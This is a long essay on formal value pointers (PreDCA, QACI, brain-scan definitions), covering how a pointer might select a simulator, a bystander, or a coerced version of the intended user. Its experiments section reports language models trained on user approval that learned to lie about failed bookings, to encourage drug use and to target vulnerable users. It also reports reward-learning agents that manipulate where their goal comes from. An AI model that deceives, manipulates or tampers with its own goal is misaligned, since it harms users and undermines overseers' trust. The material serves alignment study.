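### Can a simulator pass as the user in PreDCA?

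PreDCA removes one advantage of simulation hypotheses, on which another agent is running the AI and its surroundings. Kosoy explained to Filan that most formal models of AI require a hypothesis to predict the agent's own observations. A physical theory therefore needs rules that translate particles and fields into what a camera sees, and she considers these rules far more complicated than the theory. In her framework, a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, and the AI looks for places in that universe where its own source code is running. The true hypothesis then doesn't need the long translation rules that put it at a disadvantage.

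They do not disappear, though, and they are a particular problem for PreDCA, which looks for the user among the AI's precursors. If the AI were in a simulation, the simulator could have prevented it from existing by never starting the simulation. The simulator would therefore be a true precursor, and no evidence could show otherwise.

Kosoy's defence relies on how close an agent is to the AI in the chain of cause and effect. The AI treats every suitable agent within a certain threshold as a possible user. If a hypothesis contains no such agent, or more than one, the AI discards that hypothesis. For a simulation hypothesis there are four possible outcomes:

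| Is the simulated Alice inside the threshold? | Is the simulator inside it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The AI serves the simulated Alice |
| Yes | Yes | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| No | No | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| No | Yes | The AI serves the simulator |

Landing on a simulation of Alice is harmless if the simulation is faithful, because it then has her values. To take control, the simulator has to get inside the threshold and also push Alice out of it.

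Soto suggested that a simulator could do this by changing small details of the simulated world. The simulator might slow the simulation down so that it sees the AI's outputs before the simulated Alice does, and then lengthen the path between Alice and the AI. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to imitate the world as the AI observes it, or the AI's observations would refute it. The simulator must therefore calculate the AI's response to Alice, Alice's response to the AI, and so on, and it can't make this loop any looser than in reality.

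Soto replied that this would hold only if the AI knew every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could alter things the AI has not observed, such as some processes in Alice's brain, so that information takes slightly longer to pass through her. Kosoy thought a slight delay would not matter because Alice would still be inside the threshold. This seems right if the designers leave a reasonable margin around a typical human reaction time, and a delay long enough to exceed the margin would be easy for the AI to notice.

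Kosoy herself then raised a more serious possibility. The simulator might run only a rough model of Alice, good enough to produce the words and movements that the AI observes but too crude to register as an agent on the AI's test. Alice would then be missing from the hypothesis even without any delay, and if the simulator were inside the threshold, the AI would serve the simulator.

She saw two ways this might turn out all right. The scheme could define coarse-grained agents and accept them as possible users. Or any model good enough to imitate Alice in conversation with the AI might already be an agent with roughly her goals, so that the existing test would find it. She did not claim to know which, and said the answer probably depended on mathematics that nobody had yet worked out. The second idea is plausible for a long and varied conversation, since it is hard to imitate someone's choices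 for years without representing what she wants. It is much less plausible if the AI has seen only a few hours of Alice's behaviour.

Soto worried more broadly that the space of hypotheses is so large, and the possible attacks so varied, that no procedure designed by humans could remove every attack. Kosoy replied that cryptographers face an equally large space of attacks and still design protocols that resist them all, given certain assumptions about which calculations are hard. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of the same kind. Soto conceded that variety alone does not make a defence impossible. However, cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must do to succeed, and PreDCA will need an equally exact account of what makes a rough simulation of Alice count as Alice.

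## Landing on another agent near the person

A formal value pointer meant to pick out Alice could instead pick out Bob, a real person near her, because he may fit the description of her or take her place in the chain of events. Bob is not a copy or simulation of Alice, and this can happen without him pretending to be her or anyone attacking the scheme. The AI can know exactly who Alice and Bob are and still serve Bob if the formula refers to him.

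### Everyone who could have stopped the AI

PreDCA begins with a very large set of candidates, because any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing is a precursor, whether or not it knew about the AI or wanted it. Besides Alice and Bob, that includes a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens that could have invaded Earth long ago but didn't.

The definition may miss Alice herself. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI takes a hypothesis about the world and works out what would have followed if she had acted differently. Suppose the hypothesis states as a fact that Alice pressed the button at nine o'clock. Adding "Alice did not press the button" produces a contradiction, so the test can't determine whether the AI would have run. If the same hypothesis leaves open whether Bob unplugged the laptop, the test works for him, and it would identify Bob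 as a precursor but miss Alice.

Kosoy proposes to fix this by also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis, provided they don't take much longer to describe. One of these might specify only that Alice was at her desk at nine, which allows for her not pressing the button. Even so, Kosoy listed possible "major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors" among her main worries about the scheme. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of the research programme behind it, uses a newer name for the scheme, Physicalist Superimitation.

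### From precursors to one user

In Kosoy's first version, the AI narrows down the candidates as follows.

1. For each hypothesis about the world, it lists the precursors.
2. It sorts them into benign, malign and irrelevant. Humans are benign. Other agents that really exist in the AI's past, such as the cat, are irrelevant. An agent that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI is malign, because it is probably a simulator.
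3. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.
4. In the remaining hypotheses, it follows a combination of the benign precursors' utility functions.

The aliens are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, so the rule for simulators seems to apply to them. If they exist and the AI classes them as malign, it will discard the true hypothesis. To avoid this, the AI has to distinguish a civilization that could have conquered Earth from one that is simulating it, and both might score very highly on any measure of agency.

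Kosoy suggested several tools for the sorting, including the agency measure, an agent's computing power, and a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. She admitted she had no concrete plan for the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human thought would help much, because it would have to be very precise to exclude everything that resembles a human, and it could only cover how humans compute, not what they are physically made of.

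Even a perfect classifier would leave far too many people, perhaps nearly everyone who ever lived and some earlier hominids. Some designers may be happy for an AI to serve all of them, but then the AI does not have a pointer to Alice specifically.

Kosoy therefore added a test of how tightly each agent interacts with the AI. The AI imagines taking a random action at some moment and calculates how much an agent's later observations would reveal about that action, measured as mutual information in bits. If the AI displays one of 1,024 equally likely messages and Alice reads it, she learns 10 bits. If Bob can see from his desk only which quarter of the list the message came from, he learns 2 bits.

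The AI can also use this measure to work out who can affect whom, and how soon. Kosoy uses the term causal cone for the region the AI could influence from its launch onwards. A second cone contains everything that could have influenced the AI by a later time t. An agent in both cones has had time to notice the AI and respond. If t is soon after launch, only agents close to the AI are in both cones, and the user is, to a first approximation, the first to enter both as t increases.

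With invented figures, the candidates might compare like this:

| Agent | Time until a response reaches the AI | Information about each message |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the keyboard | 2 seconds | 10 bits |
| Bob at the next desk | 4 seconds | 2 bits |
| The cat on the desk | 1 second | less than 1 bit |
| An administrator who reads the logs | 8 hours | 10 bits |
| Aliens ten light years away | at least 20 years | 0 bits |

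A test based only on speed would favour the cat, and one based only on information could not separate Alice from the administrator. If the AI requires a response that arrives within 5 seconds and carries at least 8 bits, only Alice qualifies. It is harder to set a requirement for information going the other way, from the user to the AI, because the AI's sensors can't pick up every nerve signal in Alice's brain.

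Kosoy first suggested setting t so that only the user should have time to respond, then choosing the agent with the highest mutual information. This rule chooses someone whenever anyone responds in time, so a fraction of a bit could decide between Alice and Bob. She later replaced it with the threshold rule she also uses against simulators, under which the AI discards a hypothesis if no agent or more than one agent qualifies.

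She also came to think that the AI might not need the classifier. She conjectured that two agents will reach compatible beliefs if they share a universe, can each see what the other sees, start from compatible assumptions and don't treat their own position as special. A hypothesis that convinces the AI, including its claim about who the user is, should then also convince the user. But the conjecture might hold only if the two agents already have similar goals, which could make it circular, since the AI is supposed to get its goal from the user. It also doesn't distinguish Alice from Bob, because if Bob is the one reading the screen and typing, he meets the conditions as well as Alice does.

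### When Bob presses the button

Suppose Alice breaks her wrist on launch day. She has written the formula and made every decision, but Bob sits at the laptop and presses the button while she stands behind him and tells him what to type. Anyone who asked whose AI it is would be told it is Alice's.

PreDCA's tests give a different result. Alice and Bob are both human, and both are precursors because she could have called off the launch and he could have refused to press the button. Both can read the screen, so each learns the full 10 bits from every message. But Bob can type a response in 2 seconds, while Alice takes 5 because she has to speak and wait for him to type.

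If the threshold is 3 seconds, Bob is the only user. The AI then infers a utility function from his past actions and works for him. He has a history of helping Alice, so he probably cares about some of what she wants, but the AI will weigh her wishes only as much as he does. The AI discards the hypothesis if the threshold is 10 seconds, because both qualify, or 1 second, because nobody does. No time limit selects Alice alone, because every message she sends goes through Bob. A microphone would let the AI hear her directly, which might make her faster than Bob.

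Discarding a hypothesis is safe when the hypothesis is false, but here it is true. Suppose the AI gives 99.9 per cent of its credence to accurate descriptions of the room and 0.1 per cent to mistaken ones in which the room contains only one agent. Once the AI has discarded the accurate descriptions, only the mistaken ones influence its decisions. In some of them, Alice's voice might be a recording, or she might be a simulation too crude to register as an agent. The designers could add a rule that the AI does nothing when it has discarded most of its credence, but the AI would then stop whenever a colleague leaned over the desk.

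Alice could launch the AI herself and keep everyone else out of the room until it has identified its user, which would help more than a better threshold. The designers could also let the AI serve both people, as the first version of the scheme would have done. They would still need a rule for weighing Alice's wishes against Bob's, but the choice between them matters much less if the two share most of their values.

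### Whoever answers the file

QACI has no test for agency or closeness. Its referent is whoever writes the signed answer.

Suppose Alice is at the dentist on Monday, and Bob, who knows her password, opens the file and saves an answer so that the day isn't wasted. The formula now refers to a Monday on which Bob is using her laptop. When it substitutes "What should the AI's goal be?", Bob reads and answers the question. The signature is valid and the files are in the right time order, so the result passes the formula's checks.

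Alice could also write the real answer and still lose control of the hypothetical one. On the real Monday, the file is mostly random bits and Bob has no reason to care about it. On the hypothetical Monday, it contains a question about what a powerful AI should do. Alice may call Bob over to discuss it, which is harmless because she still decides what to write. But Bob could wait until she goes to lunch and rewrite her draft. The real interval gives little evidence about whether he would, because nobody behaves then as they would if the answer mattered.

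A longer chain of questions may increase the risk. Suppose Bob has a 1 per cent chance of writing the answer in each link, independently of the other links. A chain of 50 links avoids him with probability 0.99^50, about 61 per cent, and a chain of 500 with probability about 0.7 per cent. Bob may need only one link, because whoever writes an answer also writes the next question and can mislead the next Alice. But the links are not independent, because they all start from the same Monday morning. If Bob was abroad that day, he is abroad in every link, so the designers can remove much of the risk by choosing a day when Alice works alone.

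The signature proves only that the signer had the key. *Actor-network procedures* (2011), a paper on modelling authentication, explains that in a purely digital network anyone who knows all of a person's secrets can impersonate them, so the standard models treat an identity as a set of secrets. In such a model, Alice and Bob are a single identity if they share the password and the key. The paper extends the model to physical tokens and features, which lets it distinguish two people with the same secrets if only one has the smart card or the fingerprints, or is standing at the door.

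A QACI team could add a fingerprint reader, but the formula would use only the file the reader produces, and Bob could copy that file if he administers the laptop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of digital identity systems that avoid central authorities, calls binding a digital representation to exactly one real-world entity the most fundamental challenge for any identity system. The survey notes that biometric binding is irreversible if compromised. Alice can't change her fingerprints the way she can change a stolen password. The survey also describes having people vouch for one another, which would help only if the people who vouch for Alice are also present in the hypothetical Monday.

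The formula might also locate a backup instead of the file on Alice's laptop. Suppose the employer's server copies her question file at five past nine. The formula might replace only the server's copy of the blob, so Alice would read the original random bits and write the same answer as on the real Monday. If the signature covers only the answer, the formula treats this as a reply to a question she never saw. If the server's administrator has the key and opens the backup, the administrator's reply may count instead.

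If the signature covered the question as well as the answer, the formula could not accept Alice's old reply. The formula also favours copies close in time to the starting point of its search, which may help it pick the laptop, though five minutes is a small margin. An earlier copy would do less harm than a later one. If Alice's team generates the file on Bob's machine at eight and sends it to her at nine, a question the formula writes into Bob's copy will reach Alice, and she will answer it unless Bob answers first.

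### Descriptions and causal chains

Philosophers of language have found similar mistakes in theories of how names refer. On one traditional view, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke supposed that most people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. He also supposed that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If names worked by description, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt without knowing it. Kripke thought it obvious that they would still be talking about Gödel.

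A formula refers in the way the descriptive view says names do. QACI refers to "whoever wrote the signed answer", so if Bob wrote it, the formula refers to Bob, just as the description of the proof refers to Schmidt. This is true even if the designers were thinking of Alice, because their thoughts are not part of the formula.

Keith Donnellan had made a related point about descriptions in 1966. At a party, someone asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" about a man whose glass contains water. The description is false, but everyone understands the question and can answer it. Donnellan contrasted this with a detective who sees a mutilated body and says "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it. Kripke later replied that the words in the party question still mean whoever is drinking a martini, and that only the speaker refers to the man with the water. On either account, listeners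 can correct a bad description because they can work out whom the speaker has in mind. The formula always works like the detective's description, picking out whoever fits it, and an AI that maximizes the formula's value has no instruction to correct it.

Kripke proposed instead that a name refers through a chain of use. Somebody names a baby, others learn the name from the parents, and each new speaker means to use it as the last one did. PreDCA resembles this view because it ignores descriptions of Alice and follows causes back from the AI to the person responsible for it.

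Causal chains can also lead to the wrong place. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake. The chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island because later speakers used it that way. When Bob launches Alice's AI, the chain leads back to Bob, and no later usage corrects the reference.

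The brain-scan definition can fail in the same way. If a technician mixes up two recordings, the formula contains Bob's data and H is an excellent model of Bob. Labeling the file "Alice" doesn't change this, because the label isn't part of the formula. More data would only make H a better model of Bob.

A formula could require a candidate to pass both kinds of test, such as having launched the AI and matching a recording of Alice. Bob would then fail because he doesn't match the recording. Each added condition makes it less likely that the wrong person qualifies, but more likely that nobody does. If Alice has a broken wrist and Bob presses the launch button for her, neither of them meets both conditions.

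### Telling two people apart

Whether a machine can ever securely tie a digital identity to one physical person is partly a mathematical question. Achille and Soatto (2022) studied it in *On Binding Objects to Symbols* because artificial images had become hard to distinguish from real ones. They represent a person by the set of all data that sensors could ever collect from that person. Any actual recording is a finite part of this set, so an impostor who reproduces it may still differ from the person in the rest of the data.

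They compare a passive observer, which takes whatever data arrive, with an active one, which can choose what to look at next. When a passive observer catches an impostor, it can add the new examples to its collection, but the impostor can then learn to match those too, so the observer stays one step behind. An active observer can move the camera, change the light or ask the person to turn around. The impostor then has to match data it could not prepare in advance, and it needs some time to adapt.

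The main result is that, if the candidates differ, some finite series of challenges tells them all apart, so an active observer can expose any impostor in finite time. A passive observer has no such guarantee, because an object can always be too far away or too small to show up in its data. Even an active observer can't know when it has run enough challenges, so it has to keep checking, and its identification holds only until a check fails.

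This depends on several assumptions. The possible candidates must form a list that a program could in principle work through, which Achille and Soatto defend partly by citing a physical limit on how much information an object of a given size and mass can contain. The observer must be able to control conditions such as viewpoint and lighting, and to average out the remaining noise. The result gives no length for the series of challenges. The learning procedure behind it guesses by going through the list of candidates in order, and Achille and Soatto call this procedure "utterly useless in practice". Control also matters less for some senses than for others. In their simple model of sound, an observer gains nothing by adding its own sounds, because sounds just add together.

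The paper also shows why correct examples alone may not be enough. Suppose a learner has to guess the rule behind 6, 12 and 18. Multiples of 6 fit, but so do multiples of 3, multiples of 2 and all whole numbers. If the learner tries "all whole numbers" before the narrower rules, no further multiple of 6 will correct it. In the same way, messages Alice wrote on her laptop fit both "Alice" and "anyone who uses this laptop", and more messages from Alice won't rule out the broader reading. Messages Bob wrote on the laptop, with a note that he is not the intended person, would rule it out.

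The brain-scan definition has the same limits as the passive observer, because its record is complete before the formula begins and can't include any new response from Alice. QACI is nearly as limited, because no observer is present on the hypothetical Monday. Alice could build some checks into the chain by ending each answer with a question that only she should be able to answer, though Bob would pass if he had read enough of her notes.

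Achille and Soatto's result is about distinguishing candidates. PreDCA's AI should be able to do this easily, since it can act in the world and so could use challenges, but in the broken-wrist case it can already tell Alice from Bob. It serves Bob because its rule selects the person who responds fastest. To benefit from the result, the designers would have to tell the AI which of the two to look for, perhaps with an enrolment session before launch in which Alice answers the AI's challenges alone. Bob could then replace her only by taking her place in that session.

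## Finding the right person in a corrupted or coerced state

A formal value pointer that correctly identifies Alice, rather than Bob or a simulation of her, must also specify which state of her to use. What she wants at forty differs from what she wanted at twenty, and what she does when someone holds a knife to her throat may have little to do with what she wants. The three schemes specify different states.

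### Which moment counts

The brain-scan definition freezes a snapshot. The program H takes into the reflection session whatever Alice remembered, believed and felt when the recording ended.

QACI uses the interval from the question file's arrival on Monday morning to Alice's signed answer, and the real interval ends before the AI is launched. Leake and Persson want one recording of observations made before the question file arrives and a second made after it arrives but before the launch.

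PreDCA infers Alice's values from everything she did before the AI existed, so no single moment dominates. But it fits one utility function to all of that behavior. If Alice was devout at twenty and an atheist at forty, the function would presumably be a compromise that she never held at any age.

Each scheme therefore has a cutoff (the end of the recording, Monday morning or the launch). After the cutoff, somebody could bribe, drug or brainwash Alice without changing what the formula refers to. Even an AI that took her apart could not change what she did before the cutoff, though her earlier values would hopefully forbid it from doing so. A cutoff does not protect against earlier corruption, because the formula has no other version of Alice to compare her with.

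### Drugs, lies and threats before the cutoff

A rival who wants to influence the AI could put a sedative in Alice's drink on Sunday night, just before her recording or her QACI interval.

In the reflection session the sedative might wear off, since H has years to work and an accurate model of Alice would include her recovery. But if the whole recording comes from her sedated hours, the shortest program that fits it might describe a woman who is always slow and agreeable. The problem is worse for QACI, because every link in the chain starts from the same Monday morning. In a chain of fifty links, Alice is drowsy in every one, because she can pass on her notes but sleeping in one link doesn't make her more alert in the next. The drug has little effect on PreDCA, since one dull Sunday is a tiny part of a lifetime's actions.

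The effects of a lie can last longer than those of a drug. Suppose the rival forges a letter showing that Alice's employer plans to misuse the AI. H could discover the forgery by simulating our world on the unlimited computer, if it occurred to her to check. In QACI, each Alice has only a day, but one who discovers the forgery can warn the next. If Alice spent a month fighting her employer because of the letter, PreDCA may infer that she wanted to ruin the company.

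The rival could also threaten to hurt Alice's daughter unless the AI serves him. This threat can affect Alice's answer even in the reflection session. Nobody can reach her there, but her daughter is still outside, and the answer decides what the AI will do. With some thought, Alice should see that asking for an AI that protects her daughter is better than giving in to the rival. But she may not see this if she is frightened and has only one day to answer.

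The cutoff date affects how likely any of this is. PreDCA's cutoff is the launch, when the most people know about the project and have a reason to interfere with Alice. A brain-scan definition could use a hospital recording made five years earlier, when nobody had a reason to interfere with her.

### Reading a robbery as generosity

Suppose a man with a knife demands Alice's wallet, and she hands it over. A rule that infers simple goals from behaviour may conclude that she likes giving money to strangers.

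PreDCA's weighting, 2^(−K) × 2^g, favours goals that are short to describe (a low K) and that random policies rarely serve as well as Alice did (a high g). For example, suppose the goal "give money to anyone who asks" takes 12 bits to describe and "stay safe, and otherwise keep your money" takes 20 (both lengths are invented). If each encounter is a single choice between paying and not paying, then paying serves both goals during the robbery, and half of all random policies pay, so g is 1 bit for both. The generous goal is 8 bits shorter, so it gets 2^8 = 256 times as much weight.

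The evidence that corrects this comes from the occasions when unarmed strangers asked Alice for money and she refused:

| Evidence | g for "give to anyone" | g for "stay safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | "Give to anyone" has 256 times the weight |
| The robbery and 8 refusals | about 0 bits | 9 bits | "Stay safe" has twice the weight |
| The robbery and 20 refusals | about 0 bits | 21 bits | "Stay safe" has 8,192 times the weight |

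All 21 choices in the last row serve the goal of staying safe, and only one in 2^21 random policies does as well. Judged by the generous goal, Alice failed 20 times out of 21, and almost any random policy does at least as well.

The refusals don't rule out "keep your money, but give it to men with knives", which also fits all 21 choices. If it takes 22 bits, it still has a quarter of the weight of "stay safe". Alice's behaviour after the robbery does rule it out. She calls the police, cancels her cards and takes taxis home for a month, whereas somebody who wanted to give money to armed men would walk down the same street the next night carrying more cash.

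PreDCA's hypotheses are about the program that is Alice, not only about what that program happened to do. So in principle, an AI with a good model of her could work out what she would have done if the man had put his knife away.

Coercion that never lets up is harder to detect. Suppose Alice's partner has controlled her spending for ten years and she has learned not to argue. If he is always watching, the goals "buy what he tells you to" and "avoid his anger, and otherwise buy books" fit every purchase equally well, so an AI that favors shorter goals will keep preferring the first, however long the record is. The AI would learn more from one book she bought in secret than from another thousand obedient purchases. Without such evidence, whether it finds her real goal depends on its model of what she would do if he were gone.

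A robbery in Alice's past isn't a problem for the brain-scan definition or QACI, because she can explain in her answer that it was a robbery. Coercion is a problem for them if it is still going on when she answers.

### When the question changes the day

QACI's cutoff is weaker than the other two because events on the hypothetical Monday count. Leake and Persson's formula favours altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the real one, so Alice's Sunday is the same in both worlds, but nothing keeps the two Mondays alike after she opens the file.

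On the hypothetical Monday, Alice finds a short request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. Once she sees what her answer is for, she may panic, skip lunch, work through the night or call her sister for advice. If the news gets out, someone could threaten her within hours. As with Bob's meddling, the designers can foresee little of this from the real Monday.

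If Alice is coerced, her signature on the answer is still valid. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that switches off the siren but calls the police, and the designers could similarly give Alice a false key to use under threat. If she signed with it, the formula would find no valid answer in that version of Monday. Leake and Persson rescale the answers found from each location of the question, so that a location doesn't lose influence because its answers are hard to find. The versions of Monday in which nobody threatened her would then decide the result. A false key does not help if she is drugged or deceived, because she would use the real key in good faith.

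The designers could also run drills. If Alice had found a realistic question in the file on thirty earlier Mondays, the real one would not shock her, and her team would know how she and her colleagues react. But after thirty drills she may assume the real question is another drill and answer it carelessly.

Her own notes can mislead her too. Suppose one Alice writes down a bad argument that she finds convincing. The next Alice starts from the same morning with the same blind spots, so she will probably find it convincing as well. Later Alices tend to catch chance errors, but they may miss errors that come from Alice's own character. Alice may also ask an AI model to write the answer, in which case the formula no longer refers to her.

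### Agents that gain by changing the person

The AI that serves Alice may be the agent best able to change her. Most formal work on this danger concerns AIs that learn their goal from people while already acting on it. This work explains why designers of pointers want a cutoff.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points if banking is the right career, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It would still ask her if doing so lost it one point under either career, because 9 is more than 1. The child learns nothing from the answer, because it chose its own goal when it chose whom to ask.

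Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule that gives the probability of each goal R in each possible environment μ, such that after any history h of actions and observations

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then help it learn which environment it is in, but cannot change which goal belongs to that environment. If the child knows that its parents always agree, its learning is uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer reveals the same fact.

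Instructions about an envelope illustrate the idea. An AI told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal. An AI told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal and put it in. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the AI on, tampering is useless again. The brain-scan definition and PreDCA resemble the first instruction, and QACI resembles the third because it also refers to something that would have happened.

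In one experiment, Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The first agent learned never to ask, because asking would have replaced its 50–50 uncertainty about its goal with the less rewarding goal. It went straight for the money and earned 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. A second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked, went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

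According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with an uninfluenceable process gains nothing, under certain assumptions, by tampering with the person's feedback, except where this makes the feedback more informative. It still gains by learning more, and they warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user. A pointer with a cutoff has the same problem. The AI wants to know what Alice thought on that Monday, and the best source of evidence is Alice today, or her brain. An AI that already has a fair idea of her values will know that she objects to interrogation, but it may not have learned this in its first hours.

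Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked directly which state of a person an AI should serve. In their main example an AI can show conspiracy videos to a viewer who dislikes them. The first video costs 100 points by his standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further video is then worth 100 points to him. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Four of the rules they compare give these results:

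| Whose judgment counts | What the AI does to a viewer who dislikes the videos |
|---|---|
| The viewer as he is at each step | Shows them, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The viewer as he ends up | Shows them, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The viewer as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| The viewer as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone |

An AI that serves the viewer as he was at the start is using a cutoff, which works well here. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule makes the AI keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, the AI would turn him back into one. Likewise, if Alice was deceived the day before her cutoff, the AI would preserve her false beliefs and restore them if she recovered.

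### Experiments on people and models

The incentive in these small examples also appears in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot, on approval from simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use by users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When only 2 per cent of the users would reward such behaviour, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering out harmful conversations during training stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking at all. Other language models played the users, so the study shows what behaviour this kind of training rewards, but not how often real people would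 be deceived or manipulated.

Experiments with people in 2026 had mixed results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the readers using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the chatbot's figure to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one reader in six reported noticing any bias.

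Everyone could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between those whom the chatbot had persuaded and those who had used the search page. A rule that infers goals from behaviour would have the same evidence from both groups, that somebody passed up a dollar for a book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot had produced real conviction. But the participants were choosing among unfamiliar books, and people may be much harder to persuade about things they have cared about for years.

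Preferences can also shift when nobody is trying to shift them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

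By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisors. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT, a human advisor or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. Much of the difference from the bookshop study may be because the bookshop chatbot was instructed to sell, while this one was there to advise.

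A cutoff at the launch of a new AI doesn't protect against earlier AI systems. By then Alice may have spent years talking to chatbots, and PreDCA would count the choices they steered as her own.

### What a cutoff costs

A cutoff also excludes changes that Alice would welcome. If the cutoff is her thirtieth birthday, the AI ignores whatever she later learns from raising children, changing careers or losing a friend, unless her values at thirty already require the AI to take it into account. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point about whole populations, arguing that an AI tied closely to people's historical preferences becomes gradually more misaligned as their circumstances change.

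Serving the earlier Alice can even harm the later one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

QACI's reflection session restores some of this growth, since H can read and think for centuries. But she does so at a terminal, without new friends or grandchildren to change her mind, so she stays close to the person Alice was on Monday. PreDCA has no reflection, so it can allow for growth only if Alice's past shows that she valued it, for instance if she took evening classes or sought out people who disagreed with her.

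Alice could endorse her own growth in advance by telling the AI to follow whatever she comes to believe later, provided that nobody manipulates her into it. The AI would then need a precise way to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to do this. With the brain-scan definition or QACI, Alice can at least spend her time working out a precise answer.

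Some proposals replace the cutoff with a limit on how far the AI may move a person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares the person's preferences with those they would have developed under some baseline, such as lessons from a human tutor, and caps both the size of each shift and the total. The cap allows Alice to change, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and an AI could gradually use the whole allowance to move her in whatever direction suits it. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every possible version of the person prefers the result to the AI doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, this rule allows the AI only to do nothing, because the converted viewer can veto an action just as the original viewer can.

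Another idea is to renew the cutoff, say once a year, so that Alice's growth counts after a delay. But the AI then has a year to steer her before the next renewal. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be open to this kind of steering. Carroll and colleagues add that a person whose preferences the AI has already locked in may confirm them when asked again. Renewal would be safer if the AI had no influence over Alice in the meantime, but that is hard to arrange for an assistant she talks to every day.

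## Landing on a larger system or on a part of the person

A cutoff fixes which moment of Alice's life counts, but the formula must also specify how much of the world at that moment is part of Alice. If the boundary is too wide, the formula refers to her office, her employer or the whole universe, and if it is too narrow, to one of her habits or part of her brain.

Some agents have an obvious boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a man called Alexei playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alice has no screen or controller between her and the world. Light reaches her eyes, but caffeine also reaches her blood and a cold room slows her fingers. The laws of physics do not determine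 which of these are her inputs. A designer could draw the line at her skin, her skull or her optic nerves, and each choice gives a different program.

### The universe plus an address

In 2011, Christiano pointed out that simplicity may favour a boundary much wider than any of these. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour is essentially that description, from which we learn nothing about the person on her own.

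A stand-alone model of Alice has to contain her memories. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections, so storing even one bit per hundred connections takes 10^12 bits. A program that runs the whole universe doesn't have to store her memories, because it produces them by running her life. It needs only the laws, the starting state and an address for finding her. An address of about 330 bits is enough to pick out one cubic metre during one second, because the observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

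A program that simulates only the Earth would be far longer than one that simulates the whole universe. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, and describing the state of each one directly would take something like 10^51 bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the universe is probably simpler to simulate than the Earth because it had a simpler beginning. It also uses an analogy to explain why a short program may be so indirect. If a programming language required programmers to type every letter ten times except inside quotation marks, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to put it in quotation marks, in an ordinary language, after one laborious command that runs it. The universe corresponds to the ordinary language in this analogy.

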